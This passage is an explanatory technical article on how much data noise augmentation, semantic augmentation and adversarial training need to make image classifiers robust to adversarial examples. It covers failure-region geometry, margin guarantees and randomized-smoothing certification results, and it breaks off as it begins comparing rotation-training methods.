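# How much data adversarial training, semantic augmentation and random noise need to defend against adversarial examples

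## Adversarial examples, failure regions and what counts as data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "truck". Engineers collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which those pictures are in effect drawn. Engineers usually test a classifier by measuring how often it correctly labels new pictures from this distribution.

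Classifiers can pass that test and still fail on slightly altered pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network labelled correctly and computed changes, hardly visible to a person, that made the label wrong. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and found them for every network they studied and every picture they tried. They also altered randomly chosen pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich".

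The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They started with a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction increased the network's error. The photograph still looks like the same panda, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

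After more than a decade of work, neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Researchers now study the same small pixel changes in vision-language models, which give text answers about an image. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) points out that a change must persist through an image encoder, a stage that merges image with text, and a text decoder before it can alter the answer.

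### The error set and two kinds of error

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $D$ for the distribution of naturally occurring labelled inputs. The error set $E$ is the set of all inputs that $f$ gets wrong, and a failure region is any part of it. The clean error is the chance of a mistake on an unaltered input:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)\neq y].$$

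Clean accuracy is one minus this number.

An adversary may alter the input, but only within limits. The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the adversary may produce. For small pixel changes it is the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. For rotation it might be every version of $x$ turned by at most 30 degrees. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the robust error as the chance that at least one allowed version fools the classifier:

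$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\exists\, x'\in B(x): f(x')\neq y].$$

Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Since $B(x)$ normally includes $x$ itself, robust error can't be lower than clean error, and it can be far higher. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes. Its robust accuracy is 0% when every pixel may change by up to 8/255 of its range.

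The definition assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout $B(x)$. This is a safe assumption for invisible pixel changes, but whether it holds for rotation depends on the largest angle allowed, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

Clean error is easy to estimate by counting a classifier's mistakes on new labelled pictures. Robust error is harder to estimate because nobody can check every image in $B(x)$. Researchers instead run several strong attacks on each input and count it as safe if all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues note, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might still succeed. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) lists many proposed defences that stronger attacks later broke.

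### Rare and near

A model can have a very low error rate and still make mistakes very close to ordinary inputs, because the error rate measures the probability of landing in the failure region $E$, not the distance to it.

A classifier's errors can be too rare for random testing to find and still lie close to typical inputs. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with a toy task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million more, but a search that moved points along the sphere towards higher loss found some. The nearest error to a typical point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, while the closest pair among 10,000 random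 points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

High-dimensional geometry explains why even rare errors can lie close to most points. Almost all the surface of a 500-dimensional sphere is close to any given equator. Even if all the errors are gathered in a cap around one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else, the cap reaches nearly to the equator, where most of the points are. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is the error rate on the sphere, $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. An error rate of 1 in 10 million, which is 100,000 times lower, gives about 0.23, only a little more than double.

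It is less clear how far this argument applies to photographs. It requires a "concentrated" distribution, which roughly means that most inputs lie close to any sizeable set of them, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes that condition explicit. Real images may have enough structure not to meet this condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

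Real images do have failures that are both rare and nearby, whatever the cause. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, and it misread 2% of unaltered test digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate to 2.2%, while changes of about the same size found by searching for errors raised it to 100%. Every digit had a misread version nearby, but random noise of that size almost never produced one.

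Whether errors are rare also depends on the distribution of images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, distinguish the distribution of natural images from the distribution of noisy versions of them, because the same error set can have very different probabilities under the two. They use the example of a linear classifier, whose error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If it errs on 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-sized picture, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of 3,072 pixel values, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the original, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away.

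The contrast between input distributions can be much more extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a digit classifier and counted any answer with more than 50% confidence as a mistake, since there was no digit to find. The error rate was 98.35%, while networks of this kind misread only about 1% of real digits. The noise images that caused these errors make up nearly all of the noise distribution but have almost no probability under the distribution of real digits. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) measures robustness as the probability of failure under a stated "input model", such as one where all pixel changes within $\varepsilon$ of a picture are equally likely.

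A failure region can also be common and far away. Rotating a photograph by 20 degrees changes most of its pixel values, so the result is far from the original in pixel distance, but people often take tilted photographs.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed early on that adversarial examples might lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, spread through the space of images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A random test image would almost never land in a pocket, but every image would be close to one. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the rule looks perfect in testing, even though every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. The analogy doesn't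 explain why training would produce such a rule.

Adversarial examples were originally guessed to be improbable and finely scattered. The first part has held up fairly well, but Goodfellow and colleagues found evidence against the second. When they changed an image of a digit steadily along one direction found by search, the wrong labels covered a wide, unbroken range. Different networks also often fail on the same adversarial example, which would be unlikely if failures occurred only at very precise points.

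### Defences that change the data

A data-side defence changes the training inputs but leaves the model's architecture and how it is used after training unchanged. Other defences redesign the network, filter each input before the model processes it, or add a detector that flags suspicious inputs, as in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) observe in *It Is All About Data* that flagging is a weaker achievement than robust accuracy, because knowing that someone has tampered with an image does not tell you what it shows.

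It can be unclear whether a defence that uses noise counts as data-side. Training on noisy pictures does. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy versions of an input and combines the answers, which changes how people use the model, so it isn't a data-side defence on its own.

There are three main data-side defences:

- **Random noise augmentation** adds independent random values to every pixel of a training picture and keeps the label. It spreads the training distribution from the original pictures into a cloud around each one.
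- **Semantic augmentation** alters a picture in a way people can name, such as rotation, shift or brightness, and keeps the label. It stretches the training distribution along a few directions that somebody chose in advance.
- **Adversarial training** searches the perturbation set for a change on which the current model does badly, and trains on the result. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) calls it a brute force solution, and the search has to go on throughout training because the model's weak points move as it learns.

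### What "sample efficiency" can mean

The amount of data such a defence needs can mean any of three quantities. The first is the number of original examples, which are independent labelled pictures from the world. Learning theorists call the number needed for a stated accuracy the sample complexity. The second is the number of altered copies the defence makes from each original. The third is the number of model evaluations, or runs of the model, used to make those copies, including the backward passes used to choose a search's direction.

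These quantities can differ greatly, as in this made-up but realistic example. MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Suppose training goes through them 100 times and makes a new altered copy of each image every time. This produces 6 million altered copies from 60,000 original examples. Making the copies takes no model evaluations if they are just noisy, but 60 million if each comes from a ten-step search.

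Altered copies are no substitute for original examples. Six million noisy copies of 60,000 handwritten digits contain only the handwriting in the original 60,000. Szegedy and colleagues similarly criticized the random deformations commonly used at the time as statistically inefficient, because copies of the same picture are highly correlated.

A defence can also need few original examples but an impractical amount of computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, in a worst-case sense, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more original examples than ordinary learning. The exact form of their method trains a separate model on every possible subset of the examples, which means about $10^{30}$ models for 100 examples. The proof also assumes that each training run finds the best possible fit against every allowed perturbation.

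### How many draws it takes to hit a rare region

Suppose a failure region has probability $p$ under some named distribution, and someone draws $N$ independent inputs from it. Each draw misses the region with probability $1-p$, so all of them miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

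The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is nearly $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$. A region of probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 draws, since 1,000 draws leave a 37% chance of missing it. A region of probability 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million.

Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse to limit how common an unobserved side effect could be. If none of $n$ patients has the side effect, the upper 95% limit on its rate is $3/n$, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. For the sphere network's 20 million clean test points, the limit is 1.5 errors in 10 million, slightly higher than the 1 in 10 million that Gilmer and colleagues quote.

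The $3/p$ rule gives a number of original examples if $p$ is a probability among natural pictures, and a number of altered copies if $p$ is a probability among noisy copies of one picture. In the second case, every picture with its own failure region needs its own set of copies. If each region has a probability of 1 in 1,000, hitting the regions around all 60,000 digits takes roughly 180 million altered copies, or 3,000 per digit.

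All this assumes a blind search. A guided search can be far more efficient. Webb and colleagues guide theirs by breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. They score random inputs by how close each comes to failing, keep the fraction closest to failing, make new variations of those and repeat. If each round keeps the closest tenth, seven rounds reach an event of probability 1 in 10 million, and each round needs only a moderate number of samples.

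A defence can work with fewer than $3/p$ examples, because a model can learn to answer correctly in a region where it never had a training example, as happened on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose form suited the task, on 1 million points. It still had adversarial examples, though they estimated its error rate at $10^{-11}$ or less. At that rate, it would take about 300 billion random draws to find one error. With 50 million training points, the same kind of network had no errors anywhere on either sphere.

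## Random noise: what noisy copies teach a model

Random noise augmentation usually adds Gaussian noise, meaning that the value added to each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The training program draws new values each time it uses a picture, so over a long run the model trains on many different noisy copies centred on the original, and almost never on the original itself.

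A picture with $d$ pixel values is a point in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, the picture's noisy copies form a thin shell around it, with almost none close to the centre, where most would lie in two or three dimensions. The squared distance from the picture to a copy is a sum of $d$ squared noise values, each averaging $\sigma^2$, so the copy lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away. This distance hardly varies, because its standard deviation is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$ however large $d$ is. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072. With $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, nearly all copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original.

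Adversarial examples lie inside that shell, often less than 0.5 from the original. Noise training puts no examples there, so it can help only if learning to classify points on the shell correctly also makes the model do so for points inside it.

A noisy copy also moves very little in any one direction chosen before drawing the noise. Its movement along that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A copy can be 5.54 from the original but have moved only about 0.1 towards a given wrong answer, because the noise spreads the rest over the other 3,071 directions. By contrast, an adversary can put the whole change into the most harmful direction.

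### Small noise as a smoothness penalty

For weak noise, Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the copies teach. Take a network with a single output $y(x)$ and train it to minimise half the squared difference between $y$ and a target $t$. For a small noise vector $\xi$, the output at the noisy copy is approximately

$$y(x+\xi)\approx y(x)+\sum_i \xi_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

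Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms with a single $\xi_i$ cancel, because the noise is positive as often as negative. Their squares don't cancel, and they leave $\sigma^2$ times the squared slopes of the output. A second leftover term multiplies the curvature of $y$ by $y-t$. Bishop shows that this term is negligible at the minimum, where the network's output matches the average target. For the purpose of finding the best network, then,

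$$\text{error with noise}\approx\text{error without noise}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big\langle\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over inputs. Statisticians call a penalty of this kind Tikhonov regularization. It favours networks whose output changes slowly around the training points. For cross-entropy, the error measure most classifiers use, Bishop derives a similar penalty that gives a slope more weight where the output is close to 0 or 1.

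The sum of squared slopes equals the square of the slope in the steepest direction, which is the direction an adversary would choose. Weak noise therefore discourages adversarial examples, but only slightly. If the output is close to linear, noise of strength $\sigma$ typically changes it by $\sigma$ times the steepest slope, as does a targeted change of length $\sigma$. A random copy 5.54 away from the original therefore changes the output about as much as a targeted change of length 0.1.

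Bishop points out that a program can compute the penalty from the slopes at the original points and minimise it directly, without any noisy copies. When the noise is weak, the copies only measure those slopes indirectly. The derivation assumes a large data set, a flexible network and noise weak enough for the approximation to hold. Noise strong enough to be useful as a defence may well be too strong for the approximation, so explaining its effect needs a different argument.

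### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues start from the simplest possible failure region. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers near a picture $x$ is flat, and that it lies at distance $r$. Everything beyond it is an error, and geometers call such a region a half-space. A noisy copy is an error exactly when it moves more than $r$ towards the boundary. That movement is one normal value with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the error rate in noise, $\mu$, is

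$$\mu=\Phi(-r/\sigma),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The dimension $d$ does not appear, and it only determines how far away the noisy copies are.

An error rate of 1% gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)=-2.33$, and multiplying the magnitude by $\sigma=0.1$ gives the distance of 0.23 quoted in the previous section. In three dimensions, the typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from the original instead of 5.54, and therefore closer than the error.

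The formula also gives the highest error rate in noise that is compatible with a chosen distance to the boundary. Suppose an engineer wants no errors within 0.5 of a picture and trains with $\sigma=0.1$. The boundary must then be at least five standard deviations away, so the error rate can be at most $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million. By the $3/p$ rule, a 95% chance of seeing a failure at that rate takes about 10 million noisy copies of the picture. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes with new noise each time, which is 200 copies per picture. That is 10 million copies across all 50,000 training pictures, about the number needed here for one picture.

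Stronger noise finds nearby errors with far fewer copies. If the nearest error is 0.5 away, a 95% chance of hitting the error region takes about 7,000 copies at $\sigma=0.15$ and only 130 at $\sigma=0.25$. But strong noise also hides the content of the picture, so the model makes more mistakes on the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with $\sigma=0.6$, a model with a flat boundary needs an error rate below $10^{-15}$ to keep errors more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a benchmark of much larger photographs, changes of length 5 are almost invisible.

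### Failure regions of any shape

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, covers failure regions of every shape. The name comes from an older problem about fences: of all plots of land with a given area, a disc needs the least fence. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy lands in a set $E$, and asks which set grows slowest when it absorbs everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The answer is a half-space. If $\mu$ is the probability of $E$, then

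$$\mathbb{P}\,[\text{a noisy copy lies within }\epsilon\text{ of }E]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

When $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. With a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. No architecture or training method can raise these limits without lowering the error rate in noise.

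However, the theorem applies to noisy copies, while the half-space formula applies to the original picture, which can be much farther from an error than its copies are. For example, a model could be right everywhere within 5.7 of a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma=0.1$ it would misread about 1% of noisy copies, and most copies would lie within 0.2 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original would be 5.7 from the nearest error. So an error rate in noise doesn't prove that the clean picture has an adversarial example nearby. Experiments have to test whether the two occur together in real networks.

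### What trained networks do

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise strength at which the network misread 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which moves a picture in small steps towards higher loss while keeping it within a set distance of the original. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicts, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted. Compared with adversarial training, noise training did more to raise the noise strength the networks could tolerate but less to push errors away.

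They also checked the theorem by running the search from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. All five networks came close to the limit, so their failure regions were about as far from the noisy copies as regions of that probability can be. Adversarial training had moved errors away from the noisy copies mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

A search can miss the nearest error, so these distances are only upper estimates. For example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of one ImageNet panda photograph "miniature poodle" at $\sigma=0.08$. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found a much closer error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

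Handwritten digits are an exception to the pattern. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes better than an ordinary one but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise of strength 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that a digit network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes and makes the network's boundary far from flat.

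Noise training reduces errors in noise, but it doesn't come close to the tiny rates that the formula asks for. Ford and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network at each of several noise strengths and tested it in the same noise:

| Noise strength $\sigma$ | 0.00625 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy training pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
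| Accuracy on noisy test pictures | 96.0% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 77.5% | 62.2% |

At $\sigma=0.15$, the network classified 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. More noisy copies of the same training pictures could hardly close this gap, since the network already classifies such copies almost perfectly. To do better on noisy versions of other pictures, it probably needs more original examples.

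The failures were also spread across many pictures. For about 40% of test pictures, a network trained and tested at $\sigma=0.1$ misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. By the half-space formula, each of those pictures has a misclassified point within a distance of about 0.31.

On ImageNet, the network couldn't fit the noisy training images. With $\sigma=0.4$, it correctly classified 78.3% of them and 65.2% of noisy test images. Its accuracy on clean test images fell slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%.

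### How many copies guarantee a margin

A model's margin is the shortest distance from any training point to a place where the model's answer changes. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked how many altered copies it takes to guarantee a positive margin. They mostly studied two classes of points that a flat boundary can separate. Many boundaries fit such data, and some touch a training point, which makes the margin zero. Adding copies rules out the boundaries that put a copy on the wrong side. The guaranteed margin is the smallest margin of any boundary that still fits every original and every copy.

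A two-dimensional example shows how noisy copies help. Three copies form a triangle around an original, and all have its label. A straight decision boundary through the original would cut the triangle and put at least one copy on the wrong side, so any line that fits the data must stay outside the triangle.

Rajput and colleagues prove that in $d$ dimensions no method can guarantee a positive margin with fewer than $d+1$ added points, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images. If the boundary with the widest margin is already known, $d+1$ well-placed points are enough to guarantee that margin. In practice that boundary is unknown, so methods make small changes to each original. The number of points needed then also depends on the number of originals. For some data sets, every original in a class needs its own copy, because a boundary can touch any original without one while avoiding all the others.

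The requirement is much harsher for random copies. Suppose that the copies lie at random positions on spheres of radius $r$ around the originals, which is nearly what Gaussian noise produces when $r=\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $N$ copies in total, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{d}}\;r.$$

This is because a flat boundary moving towards an original first meets the copy that lies furthest from the original in the boundary's direction. A typical copy lies only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ from the original in that direction, and the largest such distance among $N$ copies grows extremely slowly with $N$.

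With $d=3{,}072$ and $\delta=0.01$, the margin that a million copies guarantee is at most 11% of the noise radius. At $\sigma=0.1$, that margin is at most about 0.6, although the copies are 5.54 from the original input. Guaranteeing half the radius would take about $10^{165}$ copies. Doubling the guaranteed margin requires raising $N/\delta$ to its fourth power.

The margin should be judged against $\gamma^*$, the widest margin that any flat boundary achieves on the original data, rather than against the noise radius. The defender can therefore use noise with a radius much larger than $\gamma^*$ and accept a margin that is a small fraction of that radius. Rajput and colleagues prove that if the radius is of order $\gamma^*\sqrt{d/\ln N}$, where $N$ now counts the copies of each original, then about $d^2$ copies per original are enough to guarantee a margin that is a fixed fraction of $\gamma^*$.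 For $n$ originals, the total is of order $nd^2$, which grows far more slowly than an exponential in $d$.

For 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 size, $nd^2$ is still about 470 billion, or 9.4 million copies per picture. With one reasonable choice of the constants, the noise radius would be nearly ten times $\gamma^*$ and the guaranteed margin about 18% of $\gamma^*$. If the originals form tight clusters, fewer copies are enough, because the defender only needs to surround one representative of each cluster with copies.

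If the radius is too small, the number of copies needed is exponential again, and if it is too large, copies from the two classes mix and no flat boundary separates them. Rajput and colleagues show that, for two opposing points, such mixing occurs with high probability once the radius passes about $15\sqrt{d}\,\gamma^*$ and one of the points has $16d$ copies. Choosing a good radius therefore requires a rough estimate of $\gamma^*$. This is easy to compute for flat boundaries, but there the defender could use the widest-margin boundary and skip the noise. Nobody knows how to compute $\gamma^*$ efficiently for neural networks.

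Similar results hold for some curved boundaries. Rajput and colleagues study classifiers that give a single label to the whole region between nearby training points with that label. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training point, are one example. For some data sets, these classifiers need as many as $d+1$ copies of each original to guarantee any margin, which would be over 150 million copies in total for CIFAR-10.

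All these theorems describe the worst classifier that fits the data, and training may find a much better one. Ford and colleagues trained their networks on 10 million copies, far fewer than 150 million, and noise training still moved the errors further away. The large numbers are needed for a guarantee when nothing is known about which classifier the training procedure tends to find.

### Voting over noisy copies

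Noise training leaves errors close to most pictures, but those errors are usually a small minority among the noisy copies, so a vote can overrule them. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) train a network on noisy copies. To classify a new picture, they run the network on many noisy versions of it and return the most common label. They call the network the base classifier and the whole procedure, including the vote, the smoothed classifier.

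Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy versions that get the winning label, and suppose it is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. This is the half-space formula again, with $\mu=1-p_A$. Moving the picture by some distance moves the whole cloud of noisy versions with it, and some of them may cross into regions with other labels. The winner loses votes fastest if all the other labels lie behind a flat boundary that squarely faces the movement. Even in that worst case, the winner keeps a majority until the picture has moved by $R$. The proof makes no assumptions about the base classifier.

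If a network misreads 1% of noisy copies of a picture at $\sigma=0.1$, the half-space formula predicts an error about 0.23 from the picture. The smoothed version of the same network, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies, provably gives the same answer everywhere within that distance. Smoothing doesn't remove the base network's errors, but within that distance they are too few to change the majority vote.

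The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is only useful if the network usually classifies noisy images correctly. Training on clean pictures alone doesn't prepare it for this, because the noisy copies lie on a shell far from the clean originals. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantees shrink sharply on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier is trained without noise. Varying the strength of the training noise can also help. In *CEAR* (2026), networks trained that way lost guaranteed accuracy more slowly as the required radius grew, on three image data sets.

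Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy draws to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its share that holds with 99.9% confidence. The resulting certificate gives a label and a radius for one picture.

Large radii take many draws even if the vote is unanimous. After $n$ draws that all agree, the lower limit on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/n}$. That gives a radius of about $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 draws, $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000. A radius of $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million draws. This follows the same reasoning as the $3/p$ rule, with a stricter confidence level.

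These draws require running the model at the time of use, and every new picture needs its own draws. One ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set at that speed would take over 1,500 hours. Labelling a picture without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 draws, though the procedure returned no label for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

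Several recent methods try to reduce the number of draws:

- *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a tighter confidence interval, which gets larger radii out of the same 10,000 draws.
- Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean picture. One run of it replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs, and guaranteed accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version. The training cost pays for itself after about 100,000 pictures. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, since it allows for a set share of pictures on which the predicted radius is too large.
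- Lin and colleagues treat the network as linear near each picture and calculate the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. This makes certificates nearly ten times cheaper, but they are only as reliable as the linear approximation.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test pictures that get the correct label and a certificate of at least $r$. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives only an upper limit. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They note that a radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

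A larger $\sigma$ makes it possible to certify larger radii but makes the network less accurate. For the ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 44% at $\sigma=1$.

The largest improvement since then came from cleaning the picture before classifying it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) add noise to the picture, remove it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier that was not trained on noisy pictures. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, so noisy copies are still used for training, but in the diffusion model instead of the classifier. This method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, but at radius 3 it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

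Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the remaining error to the cleaning step, which can return a picture that differs from the original. They search for noise that makes the cleaned picture as misleading as possible, and train the classifier on the results. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the three approaches:

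| Radius | Noise training and a vote (2019) | Diffusion cleaning (2022) | Cleaning plus training on misleading noise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from 100 test pictures, so each could be off by 8 or 9 percentage points. They don't clearly beat the best older results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists DensePure, another diffusion method, from 2022, among the strongest on ImageNet, with 67.0% at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2.

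Progress on CIFAR-10 has been similar. At radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 22% with Cohen and colleagues' method to 46.6% with Hedayatnia and colleagues' method. More than half of the test pictures still have no certificate at that radius, which is less than a fifth of the distance from a picture to a typical noisy copy at $\sigma=0.1$.

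## Rotation, brightness and other semantic changes

Random noise moves a picture slightly in thousands of directions, while a semantic change moves it a long way along a single line or curve. For example, adding 0.1 to each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values brightens it. If no value hits the upper limit, this moves the picture $0.1\sqrt{3{,}072}=5.54$, as far as typical noise at $\sigma=0.1$. But the noise moves it only about 0.1 along the brightness direction, and would need a draw 55 standard deviations from the average to brighten it as much. Noise training therefore never includes a noticeably brighter picture.

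*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) describes a semantic change as a function $G(x,\delta)$, where $x$ is the picture and $\delta$ is a short list of settings, such as an angle or a brightness level. Varying one setting traces a curve through the space of pictures, and varying two traces a surface. Semantic augmentation adds copies of each training picture only along that curve or surface.

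Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners, which a program can fill with black or with a reflection of the picture's edges. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained with one kind of fill were significantly less accurate on the other. Choosing between the two at random during training mostly fixed this.

### The cost of covering a few settings

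When a semantic change has only one setting, such as brightness, a few copies of a picture can cover its whole range. For example, if 21 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture have brightness changes from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, every brightness in between is within a pixel distance of 0.28 of some copy. Covering every possible picture within a distance of 5.54 of the original that closely would take at least $10^{3{,}996}$ copies.

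The number of combinations to cover grows quickly when several kinds of change can occur together. If each of $k$ settings takes $m$ values, a grid of all combinations has $m^k$ points. With ten values per setting, that is 1,000 points for three settings, a million for six and 10 billion for ten. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers from 2020 to 2025 and identifies 50 techniques for altering or generating pictures. Even if each technique could only be on or off, there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations.

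By the $3/p$ rule, the number of random draws needed depends only on the share $p$ of combinations that fail, so a failure that covers a tenth of the range takes about 30 draws to find, however many settings there are. But if a failure occurs only when each of the $k$ settings has one particular value out of $m$, then $p$ is $1/m^k$, and random sampling needs at least as many draws as a full grid has points.

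### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues studied rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size (3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet). They tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, or $31\times5\times5=775$ in total. "Grid accuracy" is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly under all 775 combinations.

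They compared three ways of training on the same original pictures:

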